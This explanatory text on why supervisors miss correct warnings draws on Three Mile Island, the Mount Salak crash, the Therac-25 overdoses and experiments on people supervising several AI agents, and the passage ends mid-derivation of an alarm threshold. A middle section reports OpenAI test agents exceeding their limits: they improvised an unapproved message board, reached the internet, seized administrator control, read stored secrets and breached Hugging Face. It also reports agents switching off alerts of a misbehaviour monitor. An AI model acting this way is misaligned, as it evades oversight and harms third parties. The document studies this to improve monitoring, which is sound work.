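The operators believed that the relief valve had shut and the system was getting too full, and they had good reasons to believe it. Their instructors had taught them never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control, and the rising level suggested that this was about to happen. The valve's indicator light also suggested that it had shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve. It would have looked the same whether or not the valve had closed.

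The rival explanation was a leak. A high water level was consistent with both a leak and an overfull system, because the gauge rises when there is too much water and, in this plant, also when the water starts to boil and steam takes up its space. Pressure was more useful, because an overfull system should have high pressure and theirs was low. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, told the Commission that he had never before seen a high level together with low pressure.

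The operators could also have tested whether the relief valve was open by closing the backup valve in line with it. This would stop the leak and let the pressure recover if the relief valve was open, as happened at 6:22, and would change nothing if it was already shut.

Several warnings pointed to the leak, and they failed at different steps. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". Any warning that appeared only on that panel probably failed at the first step.

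Edward Frederick, the other operator, did act on the warning about water in the sump. He took a phone call about it, confirmed the level on the computer and recommended stopping the sump pumps in case the water was radioactive. He had noticed, understood and believed the warning, but he never connected the water with the relief valve.

Operators saw that the drain pipe was hot but did not believe it meant the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been reading about 198°F for some time because one of the valves leaked, so a high reading no longer meant much to the people who saw it every day. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, also expected the pipe to be hot because the relief valve had just been open. That was reasonable at 4:05, but by 5:00 he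 could have tested this explanation by checking the temperature again, since leftover heat fades and a leak keeps the pipe hot.

The evidence for what these men believed is mostly their own testimony, which they gave knowing that people blamed them for the accident. Zewe remembered pipe temperatures of around 230°F, while the recorded data reached 285°F. But the men cut the reactor's emergency water supply, which supports their account that they didn't think it was leaking.

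### Mount Salak, 2012

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The captain was flying, and a representative of a potential customer sat behind the two pilots. The Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) matches the voice recording with the flight data, so readers can follow the last minutes almost second by second. The times below count from the first terrain warning.

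| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −124 | The captain shows the guest the terrain display and remarks that there is no terrain problem "at this moment". The guest agrees that it is flat. |
| −55 | The aircraft stops turning and flies south towards the mountain. The pilots appear to think they are still circling. |
| −19 | The captain tells the copilot to request a descent to 1,600 feet. |
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
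| +2 to +8 | "Avoid terrain", six times. The copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| +10 | The captain switches the terrain warning off and says, "may be ... data base". |
| +24 | Last moment at which a climb would have cleared the ridge, according to later simulator tests |
| +31 | A warning sounds that the landing gear is not down, because the ground is now less than 800 feet below. |
| +38 | Impact at about 6,000 feet |

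The captain thought he was over flat country when the aircraft's warning system told the crew to climb. Cloud hid the mountain, and the chart on board gave little information about terrain. Two minutes earlier he had looked at the terrain display and seen no mountains. The display was accurate, but the aircraft was then facing north-east, towards the sea. Air traffic control had also let him descend to 6,000 feet without objection. The controller, who was handling 14 aircraft alone, thought the flight was a military jet with permission to fly there. His radar could warn of aircraft flying too low, but nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak into it, so it gave no warning.

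Either a mountain or a fault in the terrain database could have caused the warning. The navigation displays could not show which, because they drew the mountain from the same database that the captain doubted. The radio altimeter was independent of the database, but it measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft, so it would have helped only late. The best check was the minimum safe altitude, which was 6,900 feet close to Jakarta and 13,200 feet further out, where the aircraft crashed. The crew were flying at about 6,000 feet. A crew that knew those figures would have known, even without seeing the mountain, that a terrain warning was plausible.

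Even that check takes time, and they had 24 seconds. A pilot who climbs first and checks the database afterwards loses very little if the warning was false.

The captain noticed the warning and understood it, since his remark about the database makes sense only if he knew that the message was about terrain. The failure came at the next step, when he had to believe the warning. The evidence for this is unusually good, because his words and the switch-off were recorded within about a second of each other. But he said "may be", so the recording supports only the conclusion that he guessed the database was wrong and acted without checking, rather than that he was firmly convinced.

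The evidence is weaker for the copilot. "What is that?" could mean that he didn't recognise the warning or that he couldn't see why it had gone off. The National Transportation Safety Committee preferred the second reading and took it as a sign that he didn't know about the mountains.

The captain knew the equipment, having supervised its certification tests and flown on nine of the test flights. That experience may have made it easier for him to think of a database fault, although nothing on the recording confirms this. There was also some encouragement in the manual to dismiss a warning. It required immediate action on a red warning, but it also allowed pilots who doubted the alerts' reliability to switch off the forward-looking function and contact customer support. When the captain switched the function off, the image of the dangerous terrain disappeared from both navigation displays,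 leaving him with less information if he wanted to reconsider in the remaining 14 seconds.

### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. There was no official investigation like those that followed the other two accidents, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software.

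When something went wrong, the machine could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset everything. After a "treatment pause", she could press P and carry on with the same settings, up to five times in a row. *The Operator Interface* reports that some messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and that the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. There were up to 40 pauses a day, nearly always harmless, so an operator could press P 200 times in a five-day week and see nothing bad happen.

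In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused a few seconds into a treatment, and the display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P. This repeated until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended the treatment, but the patient had already received a severe overdose.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. Because of a software error, a correction made that fast left part of the machine set up for X-rays. The machine paused, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had asked for. She pressed P to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first dose and was trying to get up when the second hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom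 was broken.

The operator thought the machine had delivered too small a dose, as it often did, but it might instead have delivered far too much. She couldn't have determined which from the error message, even if she had known the code. According to Leveson and Turner, a technician from the manufacturer later testified that 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The dose shown on the screen wrongly suggested that it was too low. The only other evidence would have come from the patient, and the equipment for hearing him wasn't working.

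Three weeks later the same operator got the same message with another patient. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and she ran into the room. The two cases don't cleanly show the value of an independent source of information, because she also knew about the accident in March, and that alone might have made her more careful.

She did not understand the warning in March, and she may have pressed P without thinking about the number at all. Her account is not enough to tell whether she did, because people find it hard to say afterwards whether they read something they had seen many times before.

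The manufacturer, AECL, had more time to think, but it also explained the accidents away. After Hamilton, it blamed a faulty microswitch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. *The Therac-25 Incidents* lists settling on a cause without adequate evidence among the serious mistakes that led to more accidents. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip where the machine had treated her. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the machine had malfunctioned until after the later accidents. In March 1986, after the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54 and suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault that could have caused one. The hospital resumed using the machine, and the second overdose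 followed within days.

The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator to reproduce the error, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed. Once they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, the electric shock was no longer a serious explanation. The engineers' failure to reproduce the fault had been weak evidence that the fault didn't exist, because they hadn't known that speed mattered and had no reason to type as fast as a practiced operator.

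### Telling the patterns apart

These accidents contain three common ways to lose a correct warning. Other alarms can drown it out, as happened with the panel at Three Mile Island. The supervisor can explain it away, like the captain at Mount Salak. Or the supervisor can acknowledge it by habit, as the operators of the Therac-25 learned to do. (The list isn't complete, since at Überlingen in 2002 a crew followed a controller's instruction against the collision warning in their own cockpit.)

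The remedy depends on why the warning was dismissed. Fewer alarms would have helped at Three Mile Island, but not at Mount Salak, where the crew had a single clear warning, repeated seven times, and no competing alarms.

The records often contain clues:

- If other alarms drowned the warning out, the log usually shows no response to it at all, while the supervisor was busy with something else.
- If the supervisor explained it away, there may be a harmless cause in a recording, a log entry or later testimony, and no sign that anyone checked it.
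- If the supervisor acknowledged it by habit, the response comes faster than anyone could read the message, and looks the same whatever the message is.

The way a supervisor dismisses warnings can change over time. If she checks a warning three nights in a row and finds the warm river each time, she has a tested explanation. On the fourth night she may reuse that explanation without checking, and by the tenth she may just press the acknowledge button. A log that records only acknowledgements will look the same on all ten nights.

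### Fixation

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses fixation, or cognitive lockup, the failure to revise an assessment as evidence against it accumulates. A wrong first diagnosis alone is not fixation. The operators at Three Mile Island could hardly have known at 4:01 that the relief valve's indicator light was misleading. By 5:15 they had low pressure, a hot pipe, water in the sump and shaking pumps, and they still thought the valve was shut.

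They weren't ignoring the evidence. They dealt with nearly all of it, one piece at a time, and for most pieces they had a small explanation that was plausible enough. A simple calculation shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an operator starts out thinking that there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak, which is odds of 1 to 99. He then sees four signs, each three times as likely if there is a leak as if there isn't. If the signs are independent, he should multiply the odds by three each time:

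1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/99

That is a 45 per cent chance of a leak, which is more than enough reason to close a backup valve. But if he goes back to 1 per cent after explaining each sign away, he never gets above odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. Each time, he is right that a leak is unlikely given this one sign. His mistake is to forget the others. (The numbers are invented, and real signs are seldom fully independent, so the true figure would be lower than 45 per cent.)

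Someone reading a case can apply this by listing everything the supervisor explained away, with the reason given each time. If the supervisor gave several unrelated excuses for signs that a single fault would explain, that is a good indication of fixation. By this test AECL was fixated too. It blamed one accident on a microswitch and another on an electric shock, when a machine that could overdose patients would have explained both. Mount Salak is a weaker example because the captain acted on one unchecked guess and the whole episode lasted 38 seconds, which left little time for evidence to build up.

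Evidence from Three Mile Island is mixed on whether a fresh pair of eyes, an often suggested remedy, helps. Kunder came in fresh at 4:45 and saw at once that the readings were strange, but the relief valve stayed open for another hour and a half. Shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, asked on a conference call whether the backup valve was shut. The operators closed it at around that time, and his question may have been the reason. But Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and another time that the operators closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. If outsiders did help, it was probably by asking about one specific valve, which is more useful than agreeing that the situation is odd.

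### Hindsight

Readers of the Three Mile Island table can see its last column, which the operators couldn't. Once we know that the relief valve was stuck open, the hot pipe looks like an obvious clue, and we easily forget that it had been hot for weeks. Woods and colleagues take it as a basic premise that knowing the outcome biases our judgement of how people reached their decisions. Another of their premises is that process and outcome are only loosely coupled, so a good decision can sometimes end badly, and people often decide badly without doing any harm.

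One way to guard against this is to imagine a different outcome. Suppose the terrain database really had been wrong and the Superjet had landed safely in Jakarta. The captain would have had the same information and done the same thing. His decision would still look bad, because he was in or near cloud, below the minimum safe altitude, and risked the aircraft on a guess he hadn't checked. But we could no longer criticize him for not knowing that there was a mountain.

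The operator in Tyler made a more defensible decision. Everything on her screen indicated that the machine had delivered 6 units instead of 202, and if it had, pressing P would have been right. Her case calls for changes to the machine and the treatment room.

A company can also hide the outcome from the people who review the case. It could give them the log up to the moment of the decision, mixed in with logs from nights when a similar warning was false, and ask what they would have done. If they can't tell the correct warning from the false ones, the company can't reasonably expect the supervisor to have done so, and it needs to give supervisors better information.

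### The warnings that never reach an accident report

Accidents are also a very biased sample of dismissed warnings. At the plant described earlier, supervisors dismissed 132 conflicting warnings in a year, of which 72 were correct and 60 were wrong. If six of the 72 led to accidents, an investigator who read all six reports would see only mistaken dismissals, although 45 per cent of the year's dismissals were right.

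The reports can mislead about causes in the same way. Suppose the supervisors blamed a faulty sensor, without checking it, in two thirds of all their dismissals. About four of the six accident reports will then mention an unchecked sensor theory, and it will look like the cause of the accidents even though it also came up in 40 of the 60 cases where the supervisor was right. Blaming the sensor without checking may still be a bad habit, but these figures can't show that it makes a dismissal more likely to be wrong.

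Real conditions pose the same problem. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. So the panel was full of alarms on the morning of the accident and on every uneventful morning before it. An investigator therefore can't learn from the accident alone how dangerous the panel was, although it wasn't harmless, since a panel that is always lit hides new alarms.

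Near misses provide some of the missing information. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant whose reactor had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The water level rose, the pressure fell and the operators interfered with the emergency water supply, just as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. There were no serious consequences.

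The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. At least one person had noticed, understood and believed the warning, but it was lost at the last step, because before the accident at Three Mile Island nobody sent the plants information about what operators should do.

Near misses include only cases where something visibly went wrong. To find out how often its supervisors dismiss correct warnings, a company has to check a random sample of all the warnings they dismissed.

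## What happens to warnings when people supervise many AI agents

Ines had two reactors to watch, and the crew at Three Mile Island had one. People who supervise AI agents may have dozens or hundreds working at once, each on its own task. Three recent experiments, all games or simulations, show some of the effects on supervisors, but no warning in them contradicted what the participant believed. For an example of such a warning, we turn to a real case, the alerts OpenAI received in the weeks before its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

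### More robots to watch

The fan-out model from robotics estimates how many machines one person can supervise. It compares how long a robot can work before it needs attention with how long the person takes to deal with it. Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a supervisor's time. While the first agent works, the supervisor can attend to four others, so she can manage five in all.

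This is optimistic because it assumes that she can switch between agents without a pause. If she needs two extra minutes to recall what each agent was doing, every visit takes seven minutes and she can manage only three agents. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later version of the model, which included such delays, cut the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36 to 67 per cent. A warning that contradicts her view takes longer than a routine request because she has to check it. Meanwhile, the other agents wait for her, as coding agents do when they ask for approval, or carry on unwatched.

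Bahodi and colleagues tested whether alerts help with this. In their study, 22 people, mostly students, watched simulated robots follow set paths across a map. Each participant played four rounds of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without warnings. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. Unless the participant steered it back, it either corrected itself six seconds later or stopped. In the rounds with warnings, an orange icon in a list beside the map marked each drifting robot. One participant preferred to watch and never intervened, so the analysis covers 21.

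With six robots, the warnings cut the average time to correct a drift by about two seconds and the median number of robots that stopped from two to none. Participants who had warnings noticed and corrected drifts about as quickly with six robots as with three.

The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that when warnings were on, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Alarm researchers would call this reliance. Bahodi and colleagues worry that it weakens situation awareness, but they didn't measure awareness with probes, and they describe no round in which a warning failed to appear. An experimenter could test this by letting an occasional robot drift without an icon and checking whether people who had learned to watch the list caught it later than people who had never had warnings.

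Participants thought the robots were more capable when there were six of them. They were partly right, because the total number of drifts stayed the same, so each robot drifted half as often. But participants' slowness to spot drifts seems to have contributed too. One said that robots they spotted late sometimes went back by themselves, "which made me trust them more". With six robots and no warnings, robots corrected a median of 18 per cent of drifts themselves, compared with none in the other three kinds of round.

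A supervisor who is too busy to respond can learn in this way that problems tend to go away. That was a reasonable lesson to draw about these robots, but it would be a bad one for Ines to apply to reactor 2, where the temperature stays perfect until the valve reaches its stop.

The experiment doesn't show whether someone supervising six agents dismisses more correct warnings than someone supervising three, because participants never had a reason to doubt a warning. Bahodi and colleagues describe no false alarms, and participants could confirm each warning with a glance at the map. They only had to notice the warning and respond with a few clicks.

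### Agents that share a mistake

Someone who supervises several AI agents can be warned without an alarm when two of them give different accounts of the same thing. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied what people do with such disagreements. They recruited 80 people online to deliver food and a generator to a storm-struck city. One AI agent suggested where to put the food and another where to put the generator. Each agent's suggestions were right half the time. Each agent also provided a map that combined data on flooding and no-go areas.

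For half of the participants, the agents had compatible models of each other, which in this experiment meant that they processed the shared data in the same way. Their two maps were always identical, and in six of the 12 tasks both were wrong. For the other half, the agents were incompatible. In six of the 12 tasks, they took turns supplying a wrong map, so one agent's mistake showed up as a conflict between the two maps. In each half, Narayanan and Feigh told 20 people how the agents processed the data and how this affected the maps, but did not explain this to the other 20.

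When the agents disagreed, participants without a briefing made better decisions on average than those with one. They also took longer and opened more of the data. Narayanan and Feigh think the unexplained conflicts made the first group more wary, while the briefing initially gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

When the agents agreed, participants without a briefing again took longer and opened more data, but this time they did no better. If the agents were wrong, both maps were wrong, so participants who checked further had nothing correct to find. For the same reason, the navigation displays at Mount Salak were no use for checking the terrain warning.

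So agreement between agents is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents are independent. If Ines has two agents that read the river temperature from the same sensor, their agreement that the river is the cause tells her little. Agents that run on the same AI model could also make the same mistake, even with separate sensors.

The results support the briefing less strongly than Narayanan and Feigh suggest. They point out that briefed participants whose agents disagreed reported less effort and improved significantly over the 12 tasks, while those without a briefing did not. However, scores rose by 1.03 points per task with the briefing and 0.57 without it, with a margin of about 0.4 on each, which is too close to show that the briefing helped people learn. Briefed participants also agreed with the agents more often without getting better at choosing when to agree, which is a doubtful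 gain when the agents are wrong half the time.

Participants in this experiment received no warning and had to spot the conflict between the maps themselves. Software could easily compare the maps and alert people to differences. The experiment didn't test whether such an alert would prompt people to check or reassure them as the briefing seems to have done.

### Correcting the wrong thing

In both games, people soon saw how well they had done. A supervisor of real agents may see a result only after several agents have contributed to it, and then have to work out which one caused any error.

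In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game. They recruited 30 people and analysed the results of 26, who each played six games as a commander with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft should defend the player's own carrier, and another suggested how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Aircraft launched early were unavailable later, so each decision affected the next, and the final score depended on all of them.

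Players scored best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together, so its advice was worth overriding. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who kept the same overall defence often changed their attack from early to late. After a good game, they mostly kept the same timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players had misjudged which decision caused the loss and which adviser to blame.

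Parakh and Feigh inferred this from how people played. They also asked players after each game whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but they have not yet analysed the answers. A player who delays an attack may blame the attack adviser, or may simply want to keep some aircraft in reserve, which Parakh and Feigh suggest is a plausible explanation. The study also had no version of the game with immediate results or with a single adviser, so we can't say that the delayed results or the second adviser caused the mistake.

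Parakh and Feigh's experiment included no warnings, so it bears on them only indirectly. Supervisors learn from experience whose warnings to believe, and they can learn the wrong lesson if they misread what happened. Suppose one agent controls the feed overnight, another controls the cooling, and the batch is spoiled by morning. If Ines blames the cooling agent when the feed was at fault, she'll doubt the next warning about cooling and trust the next one about the feed too much.

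### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from tests with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately from one another and without access to the public internet. According to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a shared message board that nobody had approved. The agents had improvised it on an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

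Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that this was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. The last column uses the six steps from noticing a warning to passing it on.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did | Step at which the warning was lost |
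|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent is using the message board, and agents are reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't say | Probably passing it on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning of the internal network, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required | Fitting it in, or acting |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the shared service, and responders find that it has been compromised | They take the service offline and repair it, and evaluations resume on 7 July | Fitting it in, in part, and passing it on |
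| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual use of accounts connected with the service | They stop the evaluations and find the link to Hugging Face the next day | None, but the breach ended on 13 July |

The first post on the message board dates from 12 May, when an agent asked for a file that its task required. About two weeks later, in late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found that agents had reached the internet. This observation came from people rather than an alarm and still had to go through the same steps. The team clearly noticed, but OpenAI doesn't say how they interpreted it or whom they told.

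The best evidence of what happened next is OpenAI's statement that, by early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Whatever the team knew in May had not reached those leaders six weeks later in a form they could use. This suggests a failure at the last step, passing the warning on. The team may also have failed to see why the messages mattered, which would put the failure at the second step, understanding.

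On 27 June, the alert got further than before. Responders investigated the scanning and traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. The agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July.

The alert was ambiguous because agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so a scan of the network could come from agents doing the test or from agents going beyond it. Telling these apart requires checking whether the activity stays within the task. By the end of the investigation, responders knew about the message board and the movement through the network, neither of which was part of the test OpenAI had designed. So they had noticed the warning, traced it to its source and found evidence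 that could show which explanation was right. They then failed either to reconcile the warning with their view of the evaluation or to act on it.

Heavy use by the agents brought the shared service down late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again.

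Of the three warnings before the breach, only this one led to strong action, and it was the only one that came with an outage. An outage is hard to dismiss because people can't use the service. Anyone who audits a warning channel could check whether staff respond mainly when something stops working, though one case doesn't show that OpenAI's staff do.

The staff understood that the service was compromised, and they repaired it. But the leaders still didn't see the importance of agents exchanging messages, although responders had found the message board eight days earlier. Judging by OpenAI's statement, the leaders revised their view of the service but didn't fit the warning into their view of the agents, probably because nobody had passed on what the responders already knew.

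Hugging Face was breached between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI describes no alert of its own during those days. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nothing in that enquiry suggests that OpenAI's staff yet suspected their own agents.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI.

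This warning did not get lost, but it was partly luck that it led OpenAI to the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the alert targeted its own systems and contributed nothing to that attack. If the agents behind that activity had drawn less attention, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the others.

### Signs that nobody put together

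The operators at Three Mile Island had most of the evidence in one room but explained away each sign separately. At OpenAI, different people may have seen different signs. The company mentions an internal team in May, on-call staff in June and incident responders in July, but doesn't say how far these groups overlapped.

In the invented example about the leak, the four signs together were reason enough to close a valve, but no single sign was. If four people each see a different sign and don't tell each other, all four can reasonably conclude that a leak is unlikely. None of them forgot the other signs, because they never knew about them. Training each person to reason better wouldn't help, because they lack shared understanding.

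Communication between agents makes this worse, because an alert about one agent may then concern all of them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. A supervisor who looked at each agent separately would have seen many agents with small problems and missed that each could build on what the others had found. OpenAI also says that messages from other agents led some to depart from their tasks. A supervisor who asks one agent about another it exchanges messages with should therefore not treat the answer as independent evidence.

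The supervisor of 1,200 agents can't study them all, but the risk in this case was concentrated in tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 of these among ExploitGym's 898 tasks. They made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. In some conditions, agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

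OpenAI calculated these figures after the breach, but whoever runs a test can usually see which tasks no agent ever completes, and could give alerts from those tasks more weight. An agent that has plenty of time but no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to look for another way.

### The missing reasons

The decision on 27 June matters most for anyone designing a warning channel, because staff had investigated the alert and knew about the message board, and the breach was still two weeks away. In its technical report, OpenAI gives no reason for the staff's advice.

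Unless we know why the staff overrode the warning, we can't tell whether they took it into account. If they had checked their reason and it still turned out to be wrong, the company needs to give them better evidence or a better test. If they had no reason, the company needs to change what happens when nobody can justify carrying on. A company that keeps a written reason for every override can tell these cases apart afterwards.

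For the independent investigation, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a different aim, which was to understand how the models behaved. It isn't entirely clear whether the early alerts fell within the period they examined. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined that period as 7 to 13 July, which would leave out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, while Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July.

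OpenAI's general explanation for the company as a whole is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may order a pause. This is consistent with a failure to pass warnings on, but it doesn't explain what the on-call staff thought on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may publish more.

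It is easy to judge the staff too harshly, because alerts that come to light through a breach are a biased sample. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The technical report doesn't give the number of other alerts that staff traced to evaluations that summer, or how many of those were harmless. If 199 of 200 such alerts came from agents doing their assigned tasks, letting an evaluation run would usually have been right, but the decision looks much worse if there were only three alerts. The message board would be a reason for concern in either case.

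OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but staff had already received and investigated the June alert 14 days before the breach. More alerts would have helped only if staff had responded to them differently. OpenAI now also has a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

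### When no alert arrives

All of this assumes that the monitor reports what it detects. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had weakened the alerts of an internal system for flagging their misbehaviour. Where agents can do this, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of safety.

If agents can switch off a monitor's alerts, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that a task went well. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks, something goes seriously wrong in 100 of them, and the monitor catches 90 of the 100 and never gives a false alarm. Of the 9,910 tasks without an alert, 10 have a serious problem, or about one in 1,000. Now suppose the agent has switched off the alerts in 30 of the 100 bad cases. The monitor still catches nine in ten of the other 70, or 63. That leaves 37 serious problems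 among the 9,937 tasks without an alert, or about one in 270, which is almost four times the earlier rate.

The supervisor can't see this from the alerts she receives. Their number has fallen from 90 to 63, which looks like an improvement, and if she trusts that trend, she will check the tasks without alerts even less often. To interpret a missing alert correctly, she needs to know whether the monitor was running during that task, and that information must come from a source the agents can't change.

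## Choosing the alarm threshold and limiting the number of alerts

Even a monitor that nobody has tampered with makes mistakes, but its designers can partly choose which kind by setting how much evidence it needs before it warns. A monitor that warns on weaker evidence catches more hazards but also interrupts people with more false alarms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory names the four possible results. If a hazard is present, a warning is a hit and silence is a miss. If it isn't, a warning is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

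Most monitors calculate a score and warn when it passes a threshold. For reactor 2, the score might be how far the cooling valve is open compared with earlier batches. Blocked strainers tend to raise this score, but so does a warm river, so no threshold completely separates blocked strainers from healthy batches. Lowering the threshold adds both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. To get more hits without more false alarms, the plant needs a better score, for instance one that also uses the flow meter.

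Suppose that a blockage develops in one batch out of 500. The monitor judges each batch once, catches 90 per cent of the blockages and wrongly warns about 5 per cent of the healthy batches. Over 50,000 batches, that gives these numbers:

| | Blockage | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 90 | 2,495 | 2,585 |
| **Silence** | 10 | 47,405 | 47,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

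"False alarm rate" can mean the share of healthy batches that trigger a warning, which is 5 per cent for this monitor, or the share of warnings that are false, which is about 97 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 5 per cent figure even though nearly all the warnings Ines received would be false.

### What one warning is worth

Only 90 of the 2,585 warnings are correct, so the predictive value is about 3.5 per cent. People who hear that a monitor catches 90 per cent of blockages tend to expect a much higher figure. It is low because blockages are rare and there are so many healthy batches that false alarms on a small percentage of them still add up to a large number.

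The same result follows from multiplying odds, as in the example of the leak at Three Mile Island. Before the warning, the odds of a blockage are 1 to 499. A warning is 18 times as likely with a blockage as without one (90 per cent against 5), so the odds rise to 18 to 499:

1/499 × 18 = 18/499, which is a probability of 3.5 per cent

If a second monitor of the same quality also warns, and its errors are independent of the first one's, Ines can multiply by 18 again:

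18/499 × 18 = 324/499, which is a probability of 39 per cent

Two monitors are independent if, when there is no blockage, a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. A second monitor that measured the water flow might be close to independent of the first. A repeat of the first message adds no evidence, because the valve is still open and the software would repeat the message whatever the cause.

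Many real cases lie in between. Suppose the second monitor also reacts to warm water, and gives a false warning in half of the cases where the first one has done so. Its warning is then only 1.8 times as likely when there is a blockage as when there isn't (90 per cent against 50), so the probability of a blockage rises from 3.5 per cent to about 6 per cent, instead of to 39 per cent.

Ines's starting estimate also depends on what she knows about the night. If somebody has seen weed at the water intake, she might start from a chance of 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 500, and a single warning would then raise it to 27 per cent. Two supervisors who know different things can therefore both be right to respond differently to the same warning.

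### When to stop for a warning that is probably false

Let p be the probability of a blockage. If Ines stops the feed and there is no blockage, she has wasted the cost of a stop, S. If she carries on and there is one, the plant pays for a miss, M, meaning the extra cost compared with having stopped in time. On average, stopping costs (1 − p) × S and carrying on costs p × M. Stopping is cheaper when

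p × M > (1 − p) × S

which rearranges to

p > S / (S + M)

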